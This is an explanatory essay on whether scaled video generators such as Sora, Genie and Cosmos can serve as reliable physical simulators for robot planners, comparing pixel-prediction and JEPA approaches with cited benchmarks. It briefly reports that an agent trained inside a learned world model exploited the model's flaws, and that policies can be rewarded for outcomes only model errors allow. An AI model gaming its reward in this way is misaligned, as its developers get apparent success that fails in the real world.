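# Will scaled video generators become reliable physical simulators for planning agents?

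## What a reliable physical simulator would have to do for a planning agent

A video generator is a model that produces video frames from text, images or earlier frames. Examples include OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Genie, and NVIDIA's Cosmos. These models learned how scenes tend to unfold by training on large collections of recorded video, and some of their makers expect that more data and computing power will turn them into general simulators of the physical world. Robots and other agents could then plan, train and be tested inside the model. How far off that is depends on what a simulator has to get right, and good-looking video is a poor guide to whether a planning agent can rely on it.

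Suppose a robot arm has to slide a block across a table to a mark 20 centimetres away, and can push the block either at its centre or near one corner. On the real table, the centre push would leave the block 2 cm short of the mark, and the corner push would turn the block and leave it 5 cm off. The robot's software doesn't have these results, but it has a camera image and a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given the past and the agent's action. Here the world model is an action-conditioned video generator, which means it takes the arm's motion as an input, so different pushes give different predicted videos. The software runs the model once for each push. Each run is a rollout, a prediction many steps long, made by feeding the model's own output back in as input. The length of a rollout in steps or seconds is its horizon. A planner, a procedure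 that compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks the best, then finds where the block comes to rest in each video and chooses the push that ends nearer the mark.

If the model exaggerates how far the block slides, the planner may choose the corner push and do 3 cm worse than it could have. That shortfall from the best available action is called regret. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected utility of the best action minus that of the planner's action, averaged over scenes. An agent can also rely on a policy alone, without planning. A policy is a function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. One trained on demonstrations would take in the camera image and push, without comparing possible outcomes. Some systems combine the two by having the policy propose the actions that the planner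 compares.

### How a video generator produces a rollout

Raw video is too bulky to predict directly, so a separate network first compresses it into latents, which are much smaller arrays of numbers that a decoder can turn back into frames. The robot world model in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) turns each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 16 numbers per cell, and merges four frames into one latent step, leaving 48 times fewer numbers than in the original video. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) also compresses by a factor of four in time, and by 32 in each spatial direction. Later stages cannot recover detail lost in this compression, which matters when a task depends on a millimetre of clearance between a gripper and a cup.

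The generator predicts video by removing noise. In one common form of training, the software takes the clean latents z of a real clip, draws random noise n of the same size, and mixes them as x(t) = (1 − t)·z + t·n, with t picked at random between 0 and 1. A transformer, a network in which each patch of the video can draw on information from other patches, receives the mixture and is trained to output n − z, the direction from clean video to noise. The training loss is the squared error of that output. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until clean latents remain.

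A video generator's output is one sample from the clips that are likely under the model, so a second run from the same start can end differently. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), current world models sample from a distribution of visual patterns, whereas a conventional simulator solves for how a physical system evolves. A planner can average over several samples to reduce the scatter, but averaging won't correct friction that is wrong in all of them.

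Text prompts give only crude control over a video generator. *World-in-World* (2025) found that precise control over the predicted motion mattered more for task success than visual quality did. Developers therefore usually take a large pretrained model and train it further on robot recordings that include the commands. In *Cosmos 3*, an action is the change in position and rotation of the camera and gripper from one moment to the next, together with how far the gripper is open. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) instead computes where the robot's joints will be, draws them as a skeleton image from the camera's viewpoint, and gives the model that image. Because this fixes the robot's motion in advance, the model only has to predict how the surroundings respond.

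Many video generators produce a whole clip at once, so early frames can depend on later ones. This doesn't work for interaction, because the agent hasn't yet chosen its later actions. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to generate the video in chunks that can depend only on themselves and earlier chunks. For each chunk, the model receives the actions for that stretch of time, removes the noise, and adds the finished chunk to the history it uses to generate the next one. All the actions for a chunk must be available before generation starts, so larger chunks can mean a longer wait for the inputs. Memory for past chunks is also limited, so the model may have to drop the oldest ones.

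*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that large video models have no separate variable for the state of the world and treat the sequence of past frames as the state. A physics engine stores the block's mass, position and velocity, but with a video generator these might be inferred only from pixels, if the frames show enough. The planner likewise has to read the block's final position off the predicted video. Wang, Deng and colleagues audited 163 papers that built such video models and found only six with an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters at run time.

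Feeding a model's output back in as input also changes how errors behave. The one-step error is the error of a single prediction from the true current state. In a rollout, every later step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, and the amplification is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks in one step. Teacher forcing trains the model only on true past frames, so it gets no practice predicting from its own imperfect ones. Researchers have studied rollout errors most closely in neural emulators, which are networks trained to replace a numerical solver of physical equations one time step at a time.

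### Three uses and what each one demands

Developers want simulators for several jobs, and the accuracy that suffices for one can be useless for another.

Ranking policies is the least demanding use, at least on paper. A robotics team with two candidate policies runs each one in the model many times, counts the successes, and keeps the better one. Errors on individual attempts can cancel out over a hundred attempts, and a model that overstates every success rate by 20 points still puts the policies in the right order. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts per policy-task pair both in the model and on the real robot. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.97, which is striking agreement, though six pairs is a small sample. Ranking is harder in practice because each policy responds to generated frames and steers the rollout in its own direction.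 *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many world models do well when they predict from true histories and degrade sharply once a policy acts on their output.

When a simulator is used to generate training data, the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) proposes judging it by whether the data improve the real robot's performance. Individual clips can be wrong in harmless ways, and developers can discard bad ones. *WoVR+* trained a model on 500 recorded attempts, generated 512 new ones and kept 480 after filtering for success. Training on these helped the policy, though less when the objects started in randomised positions. The requirement is stricter when a policy learns by trial and error inside the model, because the policy is rewarded for whatever the model scores well, including outcomes that only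 the model's mistakes make possible.

Choosing actions by search, as in the example of the block and the two pushes, leaves the least room for error. In World Action Planner, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, proposes a sequence of moves, and the world model generates a video of the result. If the video shows, say, the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the target position. The system then tries a grid of slightly different positions around the corrected one, generating a video for each, and executes the move whose video ranks highest. The outcomes of such close candidates may differ by a centimetre or less, and the robot acts on a single comparison, so errors can't cancel out as they could over a hundred trials. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss from one such step. A finer grid reduces one term of the bound, but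 not the separate term for the world model's error.

### What "reliable" means

A world model is reliable for a task if its error on the quantities that determine whether the task succeeds stays below a stated bound, over a stated horizon, for the actions the planner will try.

For the block, the deciding quantity is the final distance from the mark, the horizon is the second or two that a push lasts, and the actions are the two pushes. Let u(a) be the true score of action a and û(a) the predicted score, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every candidate. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest predicted score. Then u(a*) ≤ û(a*) + ε ≤ û(â) + ε ≤ u(â) + 2ε, so the regret, u(a*) − u(â), is at most 2ε. The true scores of the two pushes differ by 3 cm, so the planner will always choose the better one if the model's errors stay under 1.5 cm on both. An error that shifts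 every score by the same amount doesn't change which action the planner chooses, so Kim and colleagues subtract the average error across actions before they measure how wrong a model is for planning.

The clause about actions matters more than it may seem to. If the people who recorded the training data always pushed blocks at the centre, a model could predict those recordings very well while learning almost nothing about corner pushes. The data would lack what Kim and colleagues call support, meaning good coverage of the situations and actions a planner will consider. A corner push would be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data in a respect that matters, so low error on centre pushes would be weak evidence that the model could predict it. Yu and colleagues make a related distinction between predicting what usually happens next and predicting what would happen if the agent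 were made to take a particular action, which is what planning requires.

A simulator can produce plausible video without being reliable in this sense. Plausible video only has to show something that could happen, but a planner needs a correct prediction of what will happen after a particular push on a particular table. Kim and colleagues give an example in which a simulated arm has to move its tip to a target. One model produced a sharp, convincing video of the tip reaching the target, with no visible sign that the action would fail when the arm carried it out, as it did. A retrained model produced a blurred video with a ghostly double of the arm, but the planner that used it picked the best action available.

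Matching long-run statistics is also a weaker standard. A climate model can be right about a region's average rainfall without predicting which days will be wet, and a world model might be right that a third of pushed cups tip over without predicting which ones. That could be enough to compare two policies over many trials, but it is almost useless for a robot about to push one particular cup.

A reliable simulator has to predict the outcomes that matter for a task, but it does not have to match one exact trajectory. When a robot pours rice into a bowl, no simulator will reproduce the path of every grain, and the real robot could not repeat it either. The simulator needs to predict whether the rice lands in the bowl or, where chance really plays a part, how likely it is to. Yu and colleagues draw on an older idea from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, that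 a model only has to be accurate in the respects that affect the value of the policies under consideration. They argue that fidelity can only be defined relative to stated policies and outcomes.

Makers of video generators seldom publish a bound of this kind. NVIDIA evaluated its interactive Cosmos models on visual quality, speed, and how faithfully the video follows the controls. It added that their usefulness to a policy acting inside the simulator needs separate validation.

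### From learned world models to world simulators

The idea of giving an agent a learned model of its world is older than video generators. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber built a modern version with one network that compressed images, a second that predicted future compressed images, and a very small controller. They showed that an agent could learn entirely inside the learned world, although one agent learned to exploit its flaws. The Dreamer systems developed the approach until a single algorithm worked in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. DeepMind's MuZero predicted only the quantities its planner needed. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) traces a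 separate line of work in robotics to Deep Visual Foresight, a system that planned a robot's actions with action-conditioned video prediction.

Most of these models learned from agents that acted, but the large video generators learned mainly from watching video. Their developers added control later or had to infer it, as Google DeepMind did with the first Genie, which worked out the hidden actions in unlabelled internet videos of games. In February 2024, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* presented Sora and argued that continued scaling was a promising path to capable simulators of the physical world, and "world model" became a common name for video generators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, which generated environments that users could explore in real time and that stayed consistent for a few minutes. By June 2026 NVIDIA was offering Cosmos 3 as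 a video generator, a simulator and a robot policy in one network, and in October Google released Genie 4, whose stated aims included training and testing agents. Research has focused more on control than on physics. Wang, Deng and colleagues reviewed 200 works from 2018 to mid-2026 and counted control over the output as a principal contribution in 62.5% of them, and the physics engine in 17%.

There are four positions on where this leads. OpenAI's report on Sora represents the view that training video generators with more data and computing power is enough to produce general simulators. Yann LeCun holds that a model should predict an abstract representation of what happens next and leave out the pixels, most of which don't matter for any decision. Advocates of explicit physics want equations to govern the state of the scene and learned models to fill in what the equations leave out, such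 as appearance. Others think a robot doesn't need an accurate simulator as long as its predictions are good over a short stretch, because it can look at the real scene again before its next move. Many of them build world action models, which predict future video and the robot's actions together and so serve directly as policies. These camps overlap, and NVIDIA works in at least three of them. Its interactive Cosmos models can predict the consequences of actions on their own or draw the scene from a physical state that an external simulator maintains, and Cosmos 3 also runs as a world action model.

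## The case that scaling video generation is enough

People who expect scaled video generators to become general simulators usually start from language models. A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next piece of text, and larger models trained on more text gained abilities they had not been separately trained for. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to video with Sora. Sora cuts compressed video into patches, small blocks of space and time that it uses the way a language model uses words, and OpenAI found that its samples improved markedly as training compute increased. At full scale, Sora also did some things that a simulator must do. People and objects kept their shape as the camera moved around them and often reappeared after being hidden from view, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI had not built in any special machinery for space or objects, and it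 called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale."

According to the same report, Sora got shattering glass wrong and did not always show food changing when someone ate it. Sora's makers saw such failures as signs of an early model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they compared it to GPT-1, the first and weakest in OpenAI's line of language models. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the makers of Sora's successor talked about world simulators that might one day run scientific experiments.

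Runway, which sells video generation tools, had reached a similar view slightly earlier. Its *Introducing General World Models* (2023) described the Gen-2 generator as a very early and limited general world model, arguing that Gen-2 had developed some understanding of physics and motion in order to make realistic clips. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) argued more fully that progress in robotics and science depends on trial and error, that simulation makes trial and error much faster, and that world models offer "the most clear path to general-purpose simulation." GWM-1 was three separate models, for explorable scenes, talking characters and robots, which Runway hoped to merge into one.

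NVIDIA's plan for *Cosmos 3* is the most specific. In the near term, developers use the model to generate training data for robots and vehicles. They can also adapt it to a particular machine by post-training, which means training it further on narrower data or towards a narrower goal. In the long term, NVIDIA expects the model to generate whole environments in which agents learn. NVIDIA released versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters and planned one with 4 billion to run on devices.

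Google makes the boldest claims about physics. Google DeepMind (2025) credited its Veo 2 and Veo 3 generators with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics." It also called world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence, because agents could train in an unlimited range of simulated settings. In its *Project Genie* announcement, Google wrote that Genie 3's consistency enables "the simulation of any real-world scenario," including robotics. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) again lists advanced physics among the new model's features.

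These companies are much less definite about timing. OpenAI's report and Runway's announcements give no year by which a general simulator should exist, and NVIDIA puts no date on its "long term." *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) reports that at the Genie 4 press briefing, the DeepMind engineer Diego Rivas called the model early-stage and said objects and details can drift as a simulation runs longer.

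### Why lower loss should mean better physics

The analogy with language models is suggestive, but there is also a more direct argument, which starts from the training loss. As described earlier, the network sees a clean clip z mixed with noise n and tries to output n − z. Many different clips could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network cannot know n − z exactly. Let m be the average of n − z over all the possibilities that fit the mixture and the other inputs, which for a world model are the earlier frames and the agent's action. If the network outputs v, its expected loss is

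E|v − (n − z)|² = |v − m|² + E|m − (n − z)|².

The second term doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when v = m. Following m backwards in small enough steps then gives a clip drawn from the true distribution of clips given those inputs.

The same result holds for generators that predict video as a sequence of discrete tokens, though the argument is different. Their average loss is the unavoidable uncertainty about the next token plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, a penalty that is zero only when the two match.

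Now suppose the inputs determine what happens next. A camera films a falling ball ten times a second, in a scene whose scale is clear, and the ball drops 20 cm between the first frame and the second. Gravity adds about 10 cm per interval (9.8 m/s² × 0.1 s × 0.1 s), so the next drop is 30 cm. The true distribution contains only that outcome, so a model at the lowest possible loss must predict it. A model that repeated the last movement would predict 20 cm and be wrong on every clip of a falling object. Nobody has to build gravity into the network, because ignoring it keeps the loss above the minimum.

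Recorded video contains cloth, liquids, gravel, hinges and hands, and one network can learn from all of them together. In a conventional simulator, an engineer has to write and tune a model for each, and accurate numerical solvers are slow. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes training on 200 million curated clips, whereas *PhysiX* (Nguyen, Koneru and Grover, 2025) reports that the largest public collections of physics simulations hold only tens of thousands of examples. The argument is that if larger networks trained on more video keep getting closer to the minimum loss, they should also get closer to the true dynamics of everything in that video.

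The first two steps are mathematically sound. The last step may not hold for real networks, because training never reaches the minimum and a small remaining loss could still mean a large error in the physics.

### Evidence that learning from video carries over

If video training teaches dynamics as well as appearance, it should help with physical systems that look little like ordinary video. PhysiX tests this. Nguyen and colleagues started with a Cosmos model that NVIDIA had trained on natural video, then trained it further on eight sets of simulations from The Well benchmark, including sheared fluids, heat convection, sound waves in a maze and pattern-forming chemical reactions. They also trained the same network from random starting weights. To score each model, they divided its error by the natural variation in the simulated quantity, so a model that always predicted the average value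 would score about 1.

The network pretrained on video had lower error than the one trained from a random start in 23 of 29 combinations of dataset and prediction distance, tied in two and did worse in four. One frame ahead, its error was 0.147 against 0.174 on convection, and 0.090 against 0.130 on a fluid of self-propelled particles. The largest gain was on chemical reactions, at 0.021 against 0.228. At two longer distances, the random start's scores on that dataset are identical to its scores on the self-propelled particles, which looks like a copying error, so the gain there is safest to judge at one frame. On sheared fluid, the random start did better at every distance beyond the first frame. On two datasets, both networks had errors above 1 from the ninth frame on, so pretraining only reduced the error of predictions that were still useless.

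This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show what transferred. The network could have learned the laws of fluids from natural video, or it could have learned more general regularities, such as that patterns move smoothly and nearby points behave alike. Either would speed up learning on a small dataset, so we would expect a modest gain on convection in both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried three sizes of network, all starting from random weights because NVIDIA had released only the 4-billion-parameter version. They judged the 4-billion network best, the 700-million one second and the 2-billion one worst, and saw the two larger networks overfit, meaning that they fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. The top two were close, and the 700-million network beat the 4-billion one in 15 of the same 29 combinations. A defender of scaling can fairly answer that these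 results reflect scarce simulation data, and that plentiful video is the remedy. But the experiment does not show that larger video-pretrained models simulate physics better, which is the claim at issue.

In *CLAP*, Liu and Shorinwa (2026) looked for transfer between different bodies, such as robot arms and human hands. They reasoned that one model should be able to learn from all of them, because a bottle tips and a drawer slides according to the same physics whichever one moves it. But every robot has its own commands, and most videos of people have none. CLAP therefore includes a network that compresses the change between two frames into 32 numbers, enough to rebuild the second frame from the first. These "latent actions" stand in for missing commands. The main version of CLAP learns from latent actions first and then switches to real gripper positions.

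On DROID, a large and varied set of recordings from one type of robot arm, this version matched a specialist model of the same size and design trained only on DROID. It scored 0.204 for visual difference from the real video, against the specialist's 0.205 (lower is better), despite effectively training on fewer DROID examples. On Bridge, a simpler dataset from another arm, it did worse than a Bridge specialist, at 0.088 against 0.063. After further training on each robot's own data, the CLAP models beat the specialists on nearly every measure on both datasets.

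There is good evidence that data from several robots can be pooled, but the evidence about human video is weaker. Human recordings made up 2.5% of the mixture used to train the video models, and DROID made up 75%. When Liu and Shorinwa used latent actions from a network trained only on human video, the score on DROID was 0.681. Some of that gap may come from poor action labels rather than poor physics, but they concluded that robot data remain essential. All these scores measure how closely the predicted frames resemble the real ones, so they measure physics only indirectly.

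They also used CLAP to choose actions on a real arm. Two existing policies each proposed two actions, CLAP generated a video of each outcome, and a vision-language model picked the most promising. Over five tasks with 20 attempts each, the average success rate was 90%, compared with 76% and 69% for the policies alone. Much of the improvement seems to have come from spotting when a policy was reaching for the wrong object. With a red lobster as the target, for example, one policy succeeded in 20% of attempts and the other in 90%, while choosing between their proposals succeeded in 95%. That is useful, but it requires far less physical accuracy than choosing between two pushes that end 3 cm apart. Liu and Shorinwa say that CLAP cannot yet replace well-tuned physics simulators, but they expect that video models eventually could.

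### Situations the data leave out

The training loss is an average over the training data, so the guarantee covers only situations in that data. If people recorded only centre pushes, it doesn't cover the corner push. Rare cases are little better, because if one clip in a million shows a corner push, a bad prediction there barely changes the average. Recorded actions can also mislead, because people choose them for reasons the camera may not show. For example, drivers often brake because of an obstacle. If the obstacle is out of frame, a model may learn that braking tends to precede collisions and predict a crash when a planner considers braking.

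The usual reply is targeted post-training, in which developers find out where the model fails, collect or simulate examples of those cases, and train on them. NVIDIA designed Cosmos 3 for this, and the later stages of its training add recorded actions and synthetic scenes of physical interactions, robots, driving and warehouses. CLAP's improvement after training on a single robot's data also supports this approach. Adaptation can take fairly little compute. Nguyen and colleagues adapted PhysiX to two new kinds of simulation, using about a tenth of the original training compute for each.

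This is a good answer for a known task on a known robot, but it weakens the original claim because someone now has to anticipate which situations matter. A planner that searches through many actions may well try one that nobody thought to record. Liu and Shorinwa report that CLAP, like other video models, hallucinates at the edge of its training data.

Defenders' second reply is that a model doesn't need an example of every case if it has learned the underlying rule. A person who understands friction can predict the result of a push they have never seen. If the same were true of video generators, much of the argument would hold, and researchers can check this with controlled tests on simple systems whose laws they know.

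### Quantities the camera cannot see

Even with perfect coverage, the inputs may not determine the future. Suppose a block leaves the robot's pusher at 0.9 metres per second. It slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its initial speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. It stops after about 21 cm on a table with μ = 0.2 and after about 10 cm on one with μ = 0.4, but the two tables may look the same on camera. A model at the minimum loss would then predict both outcomes, in proportion to how often each occurs in the training data. This prediction is correct given what the model can see, but it leaves the planner uncertain, and averaging the two distances gives 15 or 16 cm, which is wrong on both tables.

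More history helps here. After one push, the robot has a record of how far the block slid, and a model can in principle infer the friction from the speed and distance and predict the next push. The training loss rewards this inference wherever the training clips are long enough to allow it. CLAP already uses history in a simpler way, taking six past frames and the robot's past positions as input because the action inputs alone don't determine how fast things are moving. A robot could also make a small test push before a large one.

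This reply works for friction and mass, which show up in ordinary motion. It works less well for properties that stay hidden until something fails, such as a crack in a handle. Any simulator must either be given these quantities or infer them, so the objection applies to all simulators. But an engineer can measure a table's friction and enter it in a conventional simulator, while most video generators have no such setting.

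### Appearance competes with physics

A finite network cannot get everything right, and the loss decides where its effort goes. Take a camera image 256 pixels wide that covers one metre of table. If the model puts a 5 cm block 1.5 cm from its true resting place, the mistake affects roughly 100 of the 65,536 pixels, or under 0.2% of the frame. For the two pushes in the earlier example, that is the largest error that still guarantees the right choice. Slightly wrong lighting over the whole table could easily add more to the loss, though it would make no difference to the robot. (Generators compute the loss on compressed latents, but those too describe the whole image.)

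The tokenizer in PhysiX, which turns frames into discrete tokens, introduces small rounding errors. Nguyen and colleagues note that these errors are often negligible in ordinary video but can seriously degrade a simulation, where precision matters. They had to add a separate network for each dataset to clean up the predictions.

Supporters of scaling expect the competition to ease as networks grow, since a larger network can get both the lighting and the block right. Developers can also change what the network is trained to do. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generator according to scores for its finished output, to refine the model it had trained on 200 million clips. It emphasised gains in video quality and instruction following, so the method works, but these gains don't show that it improves physics. Developers could instead score the physics directly. The part of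 Cosmos 3 that interprets video learned to judge physical plausibility from about 13,500 human answers to questions about 1,000 generated clips, and from 3,400 videos that people had rated for how well they obeyed physical laws. A model like this could detect a floating cup, but it would probably miss a block that stops 1.5 cm too far along, because both resting places look plausible. Correcting that error through post-training requires measurements from the real task.

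The companies are also relying on more than video. Cosmos 3 starts from an existing vision-language model. The product page for Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes one Gemini model that anchors the simulation in real-world behaviour and others that help keep it coherent. 喻 reported that at the launch briefing, the Google research director Tejas Kulkarni predicted more "hybrid world models," in which Gemini writes code and text that Genie takes in as it generates the scene. If the code keeps track of where things are and what rules they follow, the video generator will do only part of the simulation.

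## The case for predicting abstract states, and the case for explicit physics

If most of the training loss comes from lighting and background, one response is to stop predicting pixels. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the company AMI Labs, has argued since 2022 that a model should predict a learned summary of the scene instead. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, agrees that pixels are the wrong basis, but it wants models to produce explicit 3D geometry and physics that a program can compute with. However, a learned summary may leave out something the planner needs, and an explicit simulator needs a value for the shape, weight and friction of everything in the scene.

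### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

If the robot's table stands by a window with a tree outside, a video generator has to draw the leaves somewhere in every frame, even though nobody can predict how each one will move and they make no difference to the block. Compressing the video into latents first doesn't solve this, because the latents must describe the tree as well as the block for the decoder to rebuild the picture. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *V-JEPA 2* about blades of grass in a field. They argue that a model should learn the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore the rest.

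LeCun's design for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the version for agents, an encoder turns each frame into a vector (a list of numbers), z(t). A predictor takes that vector and the agent's action and outputs ẑ(t+1), a guess at the encoder's vector for the next frame. Training reduces the squared distance |ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)|². Because no decoder has to rebuild the picture, the encoder can omit the leaves. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of this kind that describes each frame with 192 numbers.

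This loss on its own has a useless solution. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every frame, the predictor can output that vector too, and the loss is zero even though the vector contains no information about the world. Researchers call this collapse. A video generator can't collapse in this way because its target is a real recording, whereas in a JEPA the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target.

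Maes and colleagues prevent collapse with a penalty that pushes the vectors in each training batch to spread out like a bell curve in all 192 dimensions. Checking this directly is hard, so the software picks 1,024 random directions, measures how far each vector extends along each one, and compares the results with a one-dimensional bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that matches along every direction also matches as a whole. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would incur a large penalty. The full loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times the penalty, and the encoder can make both small only by producing vectors that vary across the data in ways the predictor can predict accurately.

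V-JEPA 2 uses an older method. Its targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training never adjusts the copy directly, so it can't lower the loss just by making the targets more alike. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical support and doesn't in general minimise any well-defined loss.

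To plan with such a model, a user supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a vector z(g). The planner draws many random action sequences and rolls the predictor forward H steps under each one. It scores each sequence by |ẑ(H) − z(g)|², the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. Then it keeps the best ones, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The robot executes only the first few actions before it takes a new picture and plans again, so errors have less time to build up. The model never generates an image while planning. Planning with LeWorldModel took under a second, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a large pretrained image network.

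The search only works if states that are similar for the purposes of the task also have similar vectors. Maes and colleagues tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A small extra network could recover the block's position and angle from the vector, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.990 with the true values, and LeWorldModel succeeded more often than DINO-WM. On a 3D task with a robot arm and a cube, LeWorldModel did slightly worse than DINO-WM. A decoder trained afterwards to visualize the model's predictions in that task showed the overall scene but lost details such as the angle of the gripper.

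### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tried latent planning on physical robots. They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding patches of each clip and predicting their vectors from the rest. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. Each action was a change in the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

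With V-JEPA 2, the arms reached a target position every time. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that Assran and colleagues adapted to the same dataset, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts. V-JEPA 2 did worse at grasping alone, succeeding 65% of the time with the cup and 25% with the box.

An early version of Cosmos, further trained on DROID, was also tested with the same planning method in one of the laboratories. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of attempts at reaching but never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. This is strong evidence that predicting vectors reduces the computation needed for planning. It is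 weaker evidence about accuracy, because the Cosmos model was an early one, its planner searched fewer candidates, and each success rate comes from ten attempts.

V-JEPA 2 was also imprecise. The gripper came within 4 cm of its target, and in one test where the correct move was 10 cm sideways, the model scored a move of about 5 cm as best. These errors do little harm when a gripper is moving through empty air, because the robot can look again and take another step. They would matter much more for a single push that must be accurate to within 1.5 cm.

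The system also needed a lot of manual help. It wasn't given the camera's position, so it had to infer from the image which way was left, and Assran and colleagues tried camera positions by hand until one worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate goal images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Without these images, the planner would have had to search over much longer action sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

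### Planning at several timescales

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), AMI Labs' hierarchical version, stacks several JEPAs to plan over longer horizons. The bottom level predicts the near future from camera frames. Each higher level takes in every second vector from the level below and predicts in its own vector space, so each of its steps covers twice as much time. Planning starts at the top, where the planner searches for a few coarse actions that lead close to the goal. The first state this plan predicts becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which outputs the robot's commands.

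In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. A single-level model (the LeWorldModel design) succeeded in 18% of attempts, while a three-level H-JEPA succeeded in 73% and used less computation during planning. With four levels, the success rate fell to 63%.

The improvement seems to come from both measuring distance to the goal in a more abstract space and planning through subgoals. In the single-level space, distances to the goal were nearly the same everywhere except close to it, so they gave the planner little guidance on which way to go. The higher levels discarded the pose of the legs, which swing too fast to predict far ahead, and kept the robot's position, so distances rose smoothly along the corridors. When Zhang and colleagues planned only at the bottom level but measured distance in a higher level's space, the success rate was at most 31%. A hierarchy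 that set subgoals but shared one vector space across all its levels reached a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate, so neither change alone explains the jump to 73%.

Results on robot manipulation are weaker. In the manipulation datasets, the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed at similar speeds, and the higher levels discarded little. On Push-T, the two-level model matched or beat the one-level model, but the three-level model did poorly, probably because the recordings were so short that it could use only 58% of the training data.

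The first version had a more basic problem with DROID's real recordings, where it scored zero, the same as an arm that never moved. DROID was filmed in many different rooms, and the room stays the same throughout a clip, so a vector that records only the room is perfectly predictable. The rooms also differ enough from one another to satisfy the bell-curve penalty. The encoder therefore learned to identify the room and discarded the arm. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a loss that trains a small network to infer the action from two consecutive vectors, which it can't do if the vectors omit the arm. With this loss the method worked, and adding a second level improved it. The score compares the gripper's planned path with the path a human operator took. The next step is to test H-JEPA on a physical robot.

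Searching for a plan also still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), standard H-JEPA planning starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces those rounds with a network that proposes plans in a single pass.

The DROID failure bears on LeCun's whole argument, which depends on unpredictable things also being irrelevant. That holds for leaves, but not for a block sliding on a table of unknown friction, whose resting place is hard to predict and is what the planner needs to know. The encoder can reduce the loss by recording the resting place less precisely. As with video generators, a longer history would help, and so would losses that make the encoder keep whatever the robot's actions affect. Maes and colleagues' results on Push-T show that an encoder can keep a block's position, but the DROID failure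 shows that it won't always keep what a planner needs.

### A test in which the models ignored the actions

A more direct challenge comes from *Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), which compared latents on Push-T. Huang and colleagues trained every model the same way, to predict by removing noise, as video generators do. One model used ordinary image latents, which a decoder can turn back into pictures. Two others used semantic latents from Web-DINO and V-JEPA 2.1 (a newer relative of V-JEPA 2), networks trained to capture the content of a scene. The planner reached the goal in 25% of episodes with the image latents and in none with either kind of semantic latents, even with a larger search.

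To find out why, they took recorded actions that were known to reach the goal and ran each model with those actions, with no action, and with random actions. With image latents, the squared distance to the goal started at 0.078 and fell to 0.014 under the correct actions, but stayed at about 0.075 with no action. The model using V-JEPA 2.1 latents started at 0.206 and ended farther from the goal, at 0.584, in all three cases. It predicted almost the same future whatever the robot did, so a planner could not have used it to choose between a centre push and a corner push.

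Defenders of JEPAs can fairly answer that this wasn't their training method. Huang and colleagues trained a noise-removal model on the outputs of encoders that others had already trained. In LeWorldModel, the encoder and predictor learn together from recordings that include actions, and the predictor outputs the next vector directly. LeWorldModel did well on the same Push-T task. Frozen encoders can also work. The V-JEPA 2 robot model used one, with a predictor that learned by direct comparison with the true next vector and a further loss on two-step rollouts, and its plans clearly depended on the actions.

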